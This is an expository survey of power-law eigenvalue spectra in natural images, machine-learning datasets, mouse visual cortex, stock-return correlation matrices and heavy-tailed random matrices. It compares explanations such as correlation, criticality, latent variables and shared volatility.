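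The objects disappear because an edge requires waves of many lengths to line up. A square wave, which jumps between two levels, is proportional to sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …, and all these waves cross zero together at the jump. Shifting each wave by a quarter of its wavelength turns the sines into cosines. The power at every frequency stays the same, but narrow peaks and troughs replace the jumps because the waves' crests or dips now coincide there.

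Lee and colleagues made the same comparison with two approximately scale-invariant artificial images, one from the dead leaves model and one from a Gaussian model. The Gaussian image had no clear objects or borders. They then compared the joint distributions of brightness differences within blocks of four pixels. In photographs, the contours of these distributions have corners and cusps. The dead leaves model reproduced these features, but a Gaussian model can produce only elliptical contours. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) later solved the dead leaves model exactly and derived similar non-Gaussian distributions from it.

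The spectral exponent therefore describes correlations between pairs of pixels, not how larger groups are arranged. It also cannot explain the exponential tails that Ruderman and Bialek found, since a Gaussian image with the same exponent has Gaussian block averages of every size. Their analysis suggests that the tails come from differences in contrast between regions. Subtracting the average brightness of a pixel's surroundings left the tails in place, but dividing the result by the local standard deviation made the distribution nearly Gaussian. Mixing high-contrast and low-contrast regions produces more extreme values than any one region would. Ruderman and Bialek found the same kind of tail in a recording of *The Blue Danube*, which has loud and quiet passages.

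### The data that networks learn from

Machine-learning datasets have similar spectra. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, computed the pixel covariance matrices of five collections, including handwritten digits, items of clothing, small photographs and faces. From about the tenth eigenvalue down, every spectrum followed a power law with a rank exponent s between 1 and 1.5. The corresponding spectral exponents α are between 1.67 and 2, somewhat below that of the wood. For the clothing images, s was about 1.25 and α is therefore about 1.8. Each clothing image shows a single centred item against a blank background, so the statistics vary across the frame and the conversion from wavelengths to ranks is only approximate. Training on such data could give a network's weights part of the same spectrum.

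Adding noise to the clothing images lowered the rank exponent continuously, until it reached zero and the spectrum was flat. Levi and Oz conclude that the exponent measures the strength of correlation in the data. This is reasonable within one dataset because independent noise of equal variance weakens any correlations already present.

Levi and Oz also generated artificial Gaussian data that closely reproduced the spectra, and this result supports a weaker conclusion. They constructed a matrix whose entries change as a power of the distance between two features, computed its singular values, and drew the data using a diagonal covariance matrix with those values on its diagonal. The artificial features are therefore independent and differ only in their variances. Levi and Oz nevertheless call the data correlated, although they acknowledge that a covariance spectrum ignores spatial information.

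Levi and Oz also tested the spacing between adjacent eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of large random matrices rarely lie very close together, and the image datasets showed the same pattern. Uncorrelated Gaussian data did too, so the spacing does not help identify the source of the power law.

A newer study, *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra*, fitted power laws to the spectra of network representations of small photographs and of Wikipedia articles. It fitted the smallest eigenvalues, because these determine how slowly training converges in its later stages, and the fits give no exponent for the upper tail. A power law at the lower end is also a weaker sign of structure, since the Marchenko–Pastur law for a square matrix has one too, with the fraction of eigenvalues below λ growing as the square root of λ near zero.

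### Ten thousand neurons and a limit on roughness

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in awake mice while showing them about 2,800 natural images twice each. The covariance matrix here describes how the responses of pairs of neurons vary together from image to image, and its eigenvectors are patterns of activity across the population.

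Neurons respond differently to the same picture on different occasions, and this noise would add to the eigenvalues. Stringer and colleagues therefore showed the images twice. They found the patterns from one showing and measured how strongly the responses along each pattern agreed between the two, so that noise independent between showings averaged out. The remaining variance fell as 1/n, where n is the rank of the pattern. A line fitted between ranks 11 and 500 had a slope near one, so the spectral exponent is near two.

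The power law in the cortex's responses persisted when Stringer and colleagues whitened the images, which means filtering them so that every wavelength has equal power. This suggests that the cortex does not simply copy the spectrum of the images. The exponent did change with simpler stimuli, such as gratings that differed only in direction or images composed of a few basic patterns, for which the eigenvalues fell faster.

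They explained both results with a theorem about smoothness. A code is smooth if a small change in the picture causes only a small change in the response. Suppose the pictures vary in d independent ways. One can think of the response patterns as waves over this d-dimensional space of pictures. By the same counting as for the magnet, the pattern of rank j has a wavenumber proportional to j^(1/d). Moving a small distance through the space changes a wave in proportion to its wavenumber, so the pattern contributes j^(2/d) λ_j to the mean squared rate of change. With λ_j ∝ j^(−s), the total is

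Σ_j j^(2/d − s),

which is finite only if s exceeds 1 + 2/d. A spectrum that falls more slowly describes a fractal code, in which almost identical pictures can cause very different responses.

| Stimuli | Dimensions d | Lower limit on s | Fitted s | Upper limit on α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 1 | 3 | above 3 | 1.33 |
| Images from four patterns | 4 | 1.5 | about 1.65 | 1.67 |
| Images from eight patterns | 8 | 1.25 | about 1.5 | 1.8 |
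| Natural images | very large | 1 | about 1 | 2 |

In every case, the fitted exponent was close to the limit or somewhat above it. Stringer and colleagues argue that the cortex balances efficiency against smoothness. An efficient code spreads its variance over as many patterns as possible, which favours a flat spectrum, but a smooth code cannot have too flat a spectrum.

The exponent α approaches two in both the magnet and the cortex, but decaying correlations keep it above two in the magnet, while smoothness keeps it at or below two in the cortex. Two is the limit in both cases because the sum of 1/rank^s converges only when s is above one. The leading patterns in a smooth code therefore keep a fixed share of the variance however many neurons one records, whereas in the magnet their share shrinks as the grid grows.

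The measured exponent depends on the estimator. Noise can tilt the patterns away from the directions in which the true responses vary most. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) used simulations to show that the original method then underestimates the slope. Their method makes unbiased estimates of the average of each power of the eigenvalues, then searches for the spectrum that best matches these averages. Applied to the same mouse recordings, it gave two power laws joined at a break, with a shallow slope for the leading patterns and a slope about 20% steeper than 1/n for the rest (a rank exponent of about 1.2, or α ≈ 1.83). The 2025 journal version retains the break. They also report that about ten patterns account for around 30% of the variance, but this is not evidence for the break, because ten patterns would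 account for the same share if 10,000 eigenvalues followed 1/n exactly.

The explanation is also disputed. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) prove that a large population of neurons can represent its input accurately even when its responses are extremely sensitive, so robustness to noise does not require a smooth code. They derive the 1/n law from a trade-off between the energy neurons consume and the information they carry. Stringer and colleagues' limit is still mathematically correct, but if Tatsukawa and Teramae are right, it does not explain why the cortex has this exponent.

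Studies of other species report similar results. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a rank exponent near one in macaque visual cortex. This estimate comes from only 166 neurons, and the paper cautions that the exponent may not have converged. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* describes a power law in human brain scans that extends over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank.

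### Shared causes and the critical brain

Some neuroscientists believe that the brain operates near a critical point. The spectrum that Stringer and colleagues measured is poor evidence for this, because their method keeps only the variation caused by the pictures, and the experimenters chose the pictures. *The fractal brain*, a review of scale-free phenomena in neuroscience, leaves the role of self-organized criticality in such codes to future work. The case for a critical brain depends mostly on other power laws, particularly those for how often activity patterns occur and for the sizes of neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of activity that spread through a network.

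*Are Biological Systems Poised at Criticality?* (Mora and Bialek, 2011) discusses patterns of activity in groups of neurons. In a short interval, each neuron either fires or stays silent, and the resulting patterns can be ranked by frequency. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the statistics resemble those of a physical system at a critical point. *Zipf's Law and Criticality in Multivariate Data without Fine-Tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2014) shows that a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many neurons at once, can produce the same law.

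For example, suppose ten neurons share a firing probability that changes between intervals, taking every value from 0 to 1 equally often, and fire independently within each interval. The pattern in which all ten are silent has a probability of 1/11. Each of the 252 patterns with exactly five active neurons has a probability of 1/2,772, which is 1/11 divided by 252. In general, a pattern's probability is inversely proportional to the number of patterns with the same number of active neurons, and the resulting distribution comes close to Zipf's law. If the firing probability stayed at one half, all 1,024 patterns would be equally common.

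These neurons have no connections with one another, and nothing required tuning. In *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016) generalized the argument to any latent variable that spreads the probabilities of the observations over a wide enough range. They also applied it to language, with part of speech as the latent variable. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law across all words together but deviate from it within a single part of speech.

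But a single latent variable, like the common influence on the 100 stocks, produces only one large eigenvalue, not a power-law covariance spectrum. In *Latent Dynamical Variables Produce Signatures of Spatiotemporal Criticality in Large Biological Systems*, Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2021) simulated neurons that did not interact and responded only to several latent variables that varied over time. The model reproduced a set of power laws, including one for the covariance eigenvalues, that other researchers had found in recordings of more than 1,000 neurons in the mouse hippocampus. In later work, the same three researchers used similar models, again without fine-tuning, to produce avalanches whose sizes followed a power law.

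However, latent variables and criticality can be compatible explanations. In a magnet where every spin interacts equally with every other, one can rewrite the interaction exactly as a random field that acts on all the spins, which are independent once the field is fixed. At the critical temperature, the distribution of this field is on the verge of splitting from one peak into two. A latent variable in a neural recording might likewise be the network's collective activity, in which case criticality could cause its broad fluctuations. Snapshots of activity cannot show whether this is so, because the interacting and latent-variable descriptions assign the same probability to every pattern.

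Interventions are more informative than passive recordings. In *Cortical Circuit Dynamics Are Homeostatically Tuned to Criticality In Vivo* (2019), Ma, Turrigiano and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days and deprived them of normal vision during that time. The avalanche statistics departed sharply from those expected at a critical point, then returned to them over about 48 hours, well before the firing rates recovered. Variation in the input alone would not obviously explain why the power laws returned while the deprivation continued.

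Hengen and Shew (2025) defend the critical brain hypothesis more broadly in *Is Criticality a Unified Setpoint of Brain Function?*, a meta-analysis of 140 datasets. They attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to a choice of method unrelated to the underlying dynamics. This explanation addresses the objection that avalanche exponents are inconsistent. It is less effective against the latent-variable models, which also produce avalanche power laws, so the experiments on recovery remain the stronger evidence for criticality.

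## Stock returns: Bouchaud and Potters on correlation, noise and shared volatility

The eigenvalues of stock-return correlation matrices have a heavy upper tail, and several researchers have fitted spectral exponents of about three to it. The exponent alone does not identify the cause, because industries of many different sizes can produce such a tail, and so can a few turbulent trading days in a market where no two stocks are correlated. Bouchaud and Potters, physicists at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, studied both explanations and ways to separate real correlation from noise.

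### Estimated and true correlations

Let r_i^t be the return of stock i on day t, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. With N stocks and T days, the estimated correlation matrix is

E_ij = (1/T) Σ_t r_i^t r_j^t.

Bouchaud and Potters distinguish E from the true matrix C, which one could calculate from an endless record of an unchanging market. For 500 stocks, E contains 124,750 different correlations, and ten years of daily data contain only about ten returns per correlation. If the stocks are really uncorrelated, a typical entry is off by only 0.02, but together these small errors produce the wide Marchenko–Pastur band.

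The distortion costs investors money because Markowitz's standard method for choosing a portfolio favours the combinations of stocks with the smallest eigenvalues, which look safest, and many of these look safe only through sampling error. With twice as many days of data as stocks, the chosen portfolio appears to have 71% of the lowest achievable risk but actually has 141%, twice as much as it appears. When Bouchaud and Potters used actual stocks, the real risk was about 2.5 times the apparent risk. They suspect that heavy-tailed returns or correlations that change over time explain the larger gap.

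### Noise dressing and the threshold for a visible factor

*Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, by Laloux, Cizeau, Bouchaud and Potters, compared the spectrum of E with that of pure noise for 406 S&P 500 stocks over 1,309 trading days between 1991 and 1996. Here q = N/T is 0.31, so uncorrelated stocks would have practically no eigenvalues above 2.42. E's largest eigenvalue was 25 times that limit. Its eigenvector gives all the stocks roughly equal weight, so it represents the market as a whole, which accounted for about 15% of the total variance.

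Removing the market leaves 85% of the variance for the other eigenvalues and lowers the noise edge to 2.06. Several eigenvalues were still above that edge, so Laloux and colleagues treated the noise variance as an adjustable parameter and got the best fit at 74% of the total. The Marchenko–Pastur law then described 94% of the eigenvalues. The other 6%, about 24 eigenvalues, held 26% of the variance. Because the noise variance was adjusted to fit, the fit is only moderate evidence that the bulk is noise. A test on the eigenvectors had no adjustable parameters. The components of an eigenvector that carries no information should follow a Gaussian distribution, and those of the five eigenvectors tested from well inside the noise band did.

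A real factor can also be too weak to see. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché worked out when it becomes visible, and Bouchaud and Potters quote their result. If C has one isolated eigenvalue Λ and all its other eigenvalues are close to one, E has a separate eigenvalue at

λ = Λ + qΛ/(Λ − 1), provided that Λ > 1 + √q.

For the 406 stocks the threshold is 1.56. Two stocks with a correlation of 0.5, and no correlation with the others, produce a true eigenvalue of 1.5, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. Ten stocks with correlations of only 0.1 among themselves produce a true eigenvalue of 1.9, which appears in E at 2.55, just above the noise edge.

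A large eigenvalue Λ of C shifts by only about q in E. If C has a power-law tail, sampling noise of this kind will hardly change it, so the tail will also appear in E. It is less safe to infer a power-law tail in C from one in E, because E can have such a tail when C has none.

### A power-law tail without correlated stocks

Extreme returns are far more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. Over periods from a few minutes to a few days, the density of returns falls as |r|^(−1−μ), with a tail index μ between 3 and 5. Much of this excess comes from changes in volatility, the typical size of price movements. Volatility is also persistent. Bouchaud and Potters report that its correlation with its own past falls only as about τ^(−0.1) with the time lag τ, which is slower than the decay with distance in the flat magnet. The spectrum of E does not reflect this persistence, because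 E is a sum over days and does not depend on their order.

In *The Student ensemble of correlation matrices*, Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters (2007) calculated how volatility affects the spectrum if all stocks share it. They write each return as

r_i^t = σ_t ξ_i^t,

where ξ_i^t is Gaussian with variance one and σ_t is a random volatility that is the same for every stock on day t. The density of σ_t falls as σ^(−1−μ), and its mean square is one. Each stock's returns then follow a Student distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, whose tail index is μ.

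If the ξ_i^t are all independent, every true correlation between different stocks is zero and every eigenvalue of C is one. The returns are still not independent, because a large movement in one stock suggests a turbulent day, when the others are also more likely to move sharply in either direction. At μ = 5, the squared returns of two uncorrelated stocks have a correlation of 0.25.

The tail of E can be derived from the contribution of a single day. Day t adds a matrix with entries σ_t² ξ_i^t ξ_j^t / T, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to σ_t² times the sum of the N squared Gaussians, divided by T. The squares add up to about N, so this eigenvalue is about qσ_t². The contributions of ordinary days combine into a band of noise eigenvalues, but a turbulent enough day produces a separate eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is roughly that day's pattern of returns.

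The number of days with a volatility above s falls as s^(−μ). Setting λ = qs² turns this into the number of eigenvalues above λ, which falls as λ^(−μ/2). This is the cumulative exponent, so

α = 1 + μ/2.

With 450 stocks and 1,125 days, the eigenvalue spectrum of pure Gaussian noise would have its upper edge at 2.66. If μ = 4, three or four days in the record will typically be volatile enough to produce eigenvalues above 5. A day with five times the usual volatility produces an eigenvalue above 10.

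For tail indices between 3 and 5, α lies between 2.5 and 3.5. An exponent of two would require μ = 2, where the variance of the returns becomes infinite. (When μ is below two, matrices with independent heavy-tailed entries have the same exponent.)

When μ is above two, a longer record weakens the tail. At μ = 4, doubling the number of days halves the share of eigenvalues above any given large size. A power law in C would remain however long the record, so comparing records of different lengths could help to distinguish the two, at least in a market whose correlations stay constant.

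### Removing the turbulent days

A different estimator eliminates the tail entirely. Biroli and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood estimator, which is the matrix that makes the observed returns most probable under the Student model. It solves

Ĉ_ij = [(N + μ)/T] Σ_t r_i^t r_j^t / (μ + Σ_mn r_m^t (Ĉ⁻¹)_mn r_n^t).

Ĉ appears on both sides, so one must solve the equation numerically. The double sum in the denominator measures how volatile the market was on day t. With many stocks, this sum is close to Nσ_t², which cancels the σ_t² in the product of the two returns. This leaves only the Gaussian parts, so the spectrum again follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Biroli and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 50 to 150 stocks.

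Frahm and Jaekel, in *Random Matrix Theory and Robust Covariance Matrix Estimation for Financial Data*, had already found that with heavy-tailed data of this kind the law fails for the ordinary estimator but holds for a robust one. Their estimator corresponds to one that Tyler proposed in 1983, and *Marchenko-Pastur Law for Tyler's M-estimator* (2014) proves that its spectrum converges to the law.

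The tail in the Student ensemble therefore comes from some days being more turbulent than others for all stocks at once. Correlation, by contrast, is the tendency of stocks to move in the same direction. An analyst could separate the two by giving every return a random sign. This would remove any common direction but leave the turbulent days in place, so any tail that remained would have to come from the sizes of the returns.

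Shuffling all the returns among stocks and days is less informative. It scatters the extreme returns of a turbulent day across the table, which removes most of the Student tail even though correlation between stocks did not produce it. If a tail disappears after shuffling, the arrangement of the entries mattered, but the cause may have been a scale shared by all the entries in a row.

### Shared volatility in real markets

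Biroli and colleagues fitted the Student ensemble to 450 stocks from the S&P 500 between 2003 and 2007, after removing the largest one or two eigenvalues. The best fit had a tail index of 3.85, which corresponds to α = 2.93. The daily returns of individual stocks had about the same tail index, so the model seemed to explain the spectrum with a value measured separately from it.

A more direct test showed that shared volatility was not the whole explanation. If it had been, dividing each day's returns by that day's overall volatility should have restored the Marchenko–Pastur law. The spectrum moved towards it but stayed distinctly different. Biroli and colleagues suggested that each economic sector has its own volatility, or that the bulk of the spectrum contains real correlations. Bouchaud and Potters later called the Student model's good fit "accidental".

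Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2010), in *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical*, tested the assumption of a single volatility without using eigenvalues. A shared volatility changes the size of two returns but not their signs. The probability that both are below their medians therefore depends only on the correlation ρ between the Gaussian parts:

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This is one third for ρ = 0.5, whatever the distribution of volatility. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud found that daily stock returns in the United States and Japan depart systematically from models of this type, especially for weakly correlated pairs. They concluded that no model with one volatility for all stocks can be right, whether or not that volatility follows a power law.

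Shared volatility can still be part of the explanation, but the tail it produces need not be a power law. In *Eigenvalue Distribution of Empirical Correlation Matrices for Multiscale Complex Systems*, de Moraes, Macêdo and colleagues (2025) examined 424 stocks in the S&P 500 from January 2020 to January 2025. The Marchenko–Pastur law fitted the bulk poorly, even with q as a free parameter, though it had fitted data from the 1990s reasonably well. In their model, volatility fluctuates on several time scales, and the level at each scale varies around the level at the next slower one.

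They considered two versions of this model, one in which the volatility and the eigenvalues both have power-law tails and one in which both have stretched-exponential tails. The second version, with two time scales, clearly fit the measured volatilities better. Its tails fall roughly as e^(−c√λ), where c is a constant. On this evidence, the spectrum's tail is heavy but eventually falls faster than any power law. De Moraes and colleagues suggest that computer trading has made markets more complex, although their sample also includes the crash of March 2020, when volatility rose across the whole market.

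### A power law in the true matrix

Bouchaud and Potters also fitted a power law to C itself. They computed E for the 500 most liquid US stocks in 26 overlapping 1,000-day windows between July 1993 and April 2008. They set aside the market eigenvalue, which accounted for 21% of the variance on average. Several of the remaining eigenvalues lay well above the noise edge, and the Marchenko–Pastur law did not describe the rest well.

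The step from C to E is numerically stable, but the step back is not, because small errors in the observed spectrum cause large errors in the reconstructed one. Bouchaud and Potters therefore assumed a form for the true spectrum, calculated what sampling noise would do to it, and compared the result with the data. Their form was

ρ_C(λ) ∝ (λ − λ₀)^(−1−μ), for λ above a smallest eigenvalue λ_min.

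Bouchaud and Potters set μ to 2 and found a very good fit with λ_min = 0.35. In this formula μ describes the eigenvalues and is unrelated to the tail index of returns. It is the cumulative exponent, so the spectral exponent α is 3. Reading μ = 2 as α = 2 would imply a much heavier tail than the one they fitted.

By this fit, the second eigenvalue of C is about 10, the tenth about 4.3 and the hundredth about 1.2. The first hundred eigenvalues after the market eigenvalue span less than a factor of ten, a narrow range for a power law. Bouchaud and Potters give no uncertainty for μ. They tested the power law by replacing the estimated eigenvalues with values from the formula before choosing a portfolio. This gave the best results in two tests and came second in another, behind a simpler method that keeps the large eigenvalues and averages the rest.

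Bouchaud and Potters interpret the power law as a sign that large and small economic sectors coexist. The eigenvectors support this interpretation, because those with eigenvalues above the noise edge in real data correspond to identifiable sectors of the economy. Shared volatility alone would not produce this pattern. An eigenvalue due to a turbulent day would have that day's returns as its eigenvector, and in the Student model with uncorrelated stocks, those returns are random across stocks.

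In *Old Laces and New Pieces*, an earlier paper, Bouchaud, Potters and Laloux say that departures from the Marchenko–Pastur law suggest further structure in C, even after accounting for sectors, but they do not fit a power law. They also show that C depends on the interval used to measure returns. For stocks in the British FTSE index between 1994 and 2003, the average correlation was 0.06 for five-minute returns, 0.19 for hourly returns and 0.29 for daily returns. More sector eigenvalues emerge from the bulk as the interval grows. A spectral exponent for daily returns therefore describes the market only at that time scale.

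Akemann, Fischmann and Vivo (2009), in *Universal Correlations and Power-Law Tails in Financial Covariance Matrices*, obtained almost the same exponent from another model. They fitted it to the returns of 401 S&P 500 stocks over 970 days and found that the eigenvalue density fell with an exponent of 2.95. Their model multiplies the whole table of returns by a single random scale, whereas the Student ensemble uses a new scale each day.

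| Model | What varies | Fitted α | Correlation between stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student ensemble | Volatility from day to day | 2.93 | None needed |
| One random scale | Scale of the whole table | 2.95 | None needed |
| Power law in C | Size of economic sectors | 3 | Strong within sectors |

The model of Akemann and colleagues is the least plausible of the three as an explanation of a single spectrum. Bouchaud and Potters point out that in models of this kind, each individual matrix follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with a random width. The power law appears only in an average over many matrices, but Akemann and colleagues fitted it to a single matrix. Their data also disagree with the model in another way. The spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues should have the same decay exponent as the density, but they fitted best with an exponent of about 10.

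### Factors or many weak correlations

Economists usually explain the market eigenvalue by a common cause, such as news that affects every company. In *Collective Origin of the Coexistence of Apparent RMT Noise and Factors*, Malevergne and Sornette argue that the market factor instead results collectively from many modest correlations between stocks, which need no outside cause. If every pair of N stocks has the correlation ρ, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which grows with N however small ρ is. An average correlation of 0.14 among 406 stocks gives about 57, close to the largest eigenvalue in the data of Laloux and colleagues.

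The result still holds when the correlations vary randomly around their average. To reproduce the next-largest eigenvalues, Malevergne and Sornette divided the stocks into three blocks of about 135, with an average correlation of 0.18 within blocks and 0.1 between them. This roughly matched the real market's three largest eigenvalues, which were about 57, 10 and 8.

The bulk of their simulated spectra looked like the Marchenko–Pastur law, but a statistical test rejected the match. They concluded that the bulk also contains information, contrary to the simplest reading of the noise-dressing result. Achitouv, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2024) support this conclusion in *Signal inference in financial stock return correlations through phase-ordering kinetics*, where they developed a method to detect signals inside the continuous part of the spectrum. In the S&P 500, they found a signal among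 the largest eigenvalues of that part.

Malevergne and Sornette also report that Student returns with a tail index of three gave the same spectrum as Gaussian returns. This is hard to reconcile with Biroli and colleagues' calculation, which gives a power-law tail with α = 2.5 for such Student returns.

The spectrum of a correlation matrix C cannot show whether the correlations come from a common cause or a collective effect. Every correlation also equals ρ if each stock's return is √ρ φ + √(1 − ρ) ε_i, where φ is a factor common to all stocks and ε_i is independent noise, both with variance one. The collective and common-factor descriptions give the same C, just as interacting spins and a shared random field describe the same mean-field magnet. Malevergne and Sornette call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Burda, Jarosz and colleagues, in *Applying Free Random Variables to Random Matrix Analysis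 of Financial Data*, mention herding among investors as one possible reason for the market eigenvalue. Testing that idea would require evidence of how investors respond to one another, in addition to the correlations in prices.

### Sector sizes and the critical market

Neither account of the market eigenvalue explains a power law, because a few blocks of similar size produce only a few large eigenvalues. A power law requires sectors with a wide range of sizes. Marsili found such a range in *Dissecting financial markets*, which grouped the 2,000 most actively traded stocks on the New York Stock Exchange by how their prices moved between 1990 and 1999, after removing the movement of the whole market. The number of groups with more than n stocks fell as 1/n, which is Zipf's law. Official industry categories did not follow this law, so Marsili attributed it to interactions in the market and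 saw it as strong support for a "self-organized critical market".

These groups also imply a spectral exponent. The sum of all the correlations within a group of n stocks grew as n^1.66. Dividing this sum by n gives approximately the group's largest eigenvalue, which therefore grows as n^0.66. The number of groups larger than n falls as 1/n, so the number of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(−1.5), which makes α about 2.5. If large groups were as tightly correlated as small ones, α would be two.

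The power law in C thus plausibly results from real correlation, but that does not establish criticality. Groups with a power-law distribution of sizes are enough to produce the tail, just as independent discs are enough in the dead leaves model of images. Marsili's evidence for interaction is that the official categories have a different size distribution, but this could also mean that those categories classify companies badly.

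Bouchaud and Potters cite Marsili's work for the sizes of sectors but do not adopt the critical interpretation. They infer a hierarchy of sectors from the power law in C, and they attribute the power law of the Student ensemble to turbulent days, whose effect a better estimator should remove. Malevergne and Sornette describe a "self-organized macroscopic state", but they mean the market factor, which requires only a nonzero average correlation. They make no claim about power-law spectra.

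## Random matrices with heavy-tailed independent entries

In the Student ensemble of stock returns, no two stocks are correlated, but all of them share the day's volatility. Even when every entry in the table is independent of the others, the spectrum can have a power-law tail, with the same formula for its exponent, provided extreme entries are common enough. Such a matrix contains no correlation at any scale, so it would be wrong to infer correlation from the power law here.

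### Lévy matrices

Independent variables with a tail index μ below two have infinite variance, so the central limit theorem does not apply to them. Their rescaled sum approaches a Lévy distribution, which has the same power-law tail as the variables. In 1994 Cizeau and Bouchaud studied the matrix counterpart, the Lévy matrix, which is a large symmetric matrix whose entries are independent, apart from the symmetry, and have a tail index below two.

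Cizeau and Bouchaud calculated the spectrum by adding one row and column to the matrix and working out the effect. The new row affects the result through a weighted sum of its squared entries. When the variance is finite, this sum is nearly the same for every row, which is why the usual spectrum has a definite shape. In a Lévy matrix, the squared entries have a tail index of μ/2, which is below one, so even their mean is infinite. A few of the largest terms dominate the sum, and it varies widely from row to row however large the matrix is. In *Random Lévy Matrices Revisited*, Burda, Jurkiewicz and colleagues corrected one of the original equations and found that their solution matched simulated spectra from matrices with only 100 rows.

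Ben Arous and Guionnet (2007), in *The Spectrum of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, proved that the eigenvalue density of a Lévy matrix falls with exponent 1 + μ, the same exponent as the density of its entries. They wrote that they could not make sense of the original strategy, and they used a different one. Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet (2008), in *Spectral measure of heavy tailed band and covariance random matrices*, proved that the density falls as λ^(−1−μ/2) for covariance matrices and W-transpose-W.

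### One large entry makes one large eigenvalue

A small example shows where this exponent comes from. If W has rows (100, 1) and (1, 1), then WᵀW has 10,001 and 2 on the diagonal and 101 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are about 0.98 and 10,002, and the larger is almost exactly the square of the largest entry of W.

The same happens in a large matrix if one entry x dwarfs the rest of its row and column. The next-largest entry almost always lies in a different row and a different column, so it produces a separate eigenvalue near its own square, and so on down the list. In a matrix with M rows and N columns, the number of entries larger than u in magnitude is proportional to NMu^(−μ). Since λ = u², the number of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(−μ/2), just as in the Student ensemble, and again

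α = 1 + μ/2.

The argument is heuristic, but it reproduces the theorem of Belinschi and colleagues, including the constant in front of the power law.

As before, α = 2 corresponds to μ = 2, the border between finite and infinite variance. A matrix of independent entries with μ = 1.8 has a spectral exponent of 1.9, which is near two.

The formula is the same as for the Student ensemble because in both cases an eigenvalue is proportional to the square of a variable with tail index μ. But a turbulent day in the Student ensemble enlarges a whole row of returns, whereas a single large independent entry must outweigh all the ordinary entries around it. The formula therefore describes the Student spectrum at any μ, but for very large matrices with independent entries it applies only when μ is below two.

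### When an entry escapes the bulk

Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, worked out how large an entry must be to have any visible effect. They took a matrix of independent entries with variance one, whose spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, and replaced one entry with a large value S. With M rows and N columns, nothing happens to the largest eigenvalue until S exceeds (NM)^(1/4). Above that threshold, one eigenvalue of W-transpose-W, divided by M, separates from the bulk and sits at

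λ = (q + S²/M)(1 + M/S²), where q = N/M.

For a square matrix with 1,000 rows, the threshold is 31.6, whose square is 1,000. An ordinary column also has a squared length of about 1,000, so a single entry stands out only if its square is at least about as large as the sum of the squares of the other entries in its column.

Whether a large random matrix contains entries above √N depends on the tail exponent μ. If an entry exceeds u with probability A^μ u^(−μ), where A sets the size of the tail, the expected number of entries above √N in an N × N matrix is A^μ N^(2−μ/2). As N increases, this number shrinks when μ is above four and grows when μ is below four.

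| Tail index μ | Spectrum of a very large matrix | Eigenvalues beyond the noise edge | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Marchenko–Pastur | Eventually none | Settles at the edge |
| Between 2 and 4 | Marchenko–Pastur | Number grows as N^(2−μ/2), share vanishes | Grows as N^(4/μ−1) |
| Below 2 | Power law, α = 1 + μ/2 | There is no edge | Grows as N^(4/μ−1) |

Soshnikov proved in *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues of Wigner Random Matrices* that the top eigenvalues of symmetric matrices follow the largest entries when μ is below two. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, extended this to every μ below four and to covariance matrices. In that range the largest eigenvalue varies widely between matrices of the same kind. At μ = 3, their limiting distribution implies that one covariance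 matrix in ten has a largest eigenvalue at least 3.5 times the median.

The change at μ = 4 is sharp only in the limit of large matrices. In one simulation by Biroli and colleagues with μ = 5 and 1,000 rows, about three quarters of the matrices still had an entry above the threshold. Their financial example uses independent returns with μ = 3, 500 stocks and 1,000 observations. The Marchenko–Pastur noise edge is at 2.91, but the largest eigenvalue is typically about 8. They describe such eigenvalues as having "no information content", but an analyst who relied on the edge would mistake this one for a factor.

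### A tail that vanishes in the limit

Martin and Mahoney's table of these regimes contradicts the one above. For μ between 2 and 4, their table gives a power law with exponent 1 + μ/2 as the limiting spectrum. This is wrong, because the Marchenko–Pastur law for independent, identically distributed entries holds whenever their variance is finite, which it is for every μ above 2. The power law does correctly describe the largest eigenvalues.

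In a square matrix with 1,000 rows, entries of variance one and μ = 3, about 32 of the million entries exceed 31.6 if the probability that an entry exceeds u is close to u^(−3) in the tail. Each of these entries produces an eigenvalue above the noise edge, which is at 4. The largest entry is around 100, and its eigenvalue is about 12. A histogram of the spectrum has a visible tail containing about 3% of the eigenvalues. The number depends on the distribution, and Student entries with the same variance and tail index would give about 13 such eigenvalues.

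With 100,000 rows, the tail contains about 316 eigenvalues, or 0.3% of the total. With ten million rows, it contains about 3,200, or 0.03%. The tail gains eigenvalues and extends further as the matrix grows, but a spectrum's limiting density measures the share of eigenvalues at each size, and the tail's share goes to zero. Martin and Mahoney acknowledge that the density can tend to zero while the number of large eigenvalues keeps growing.

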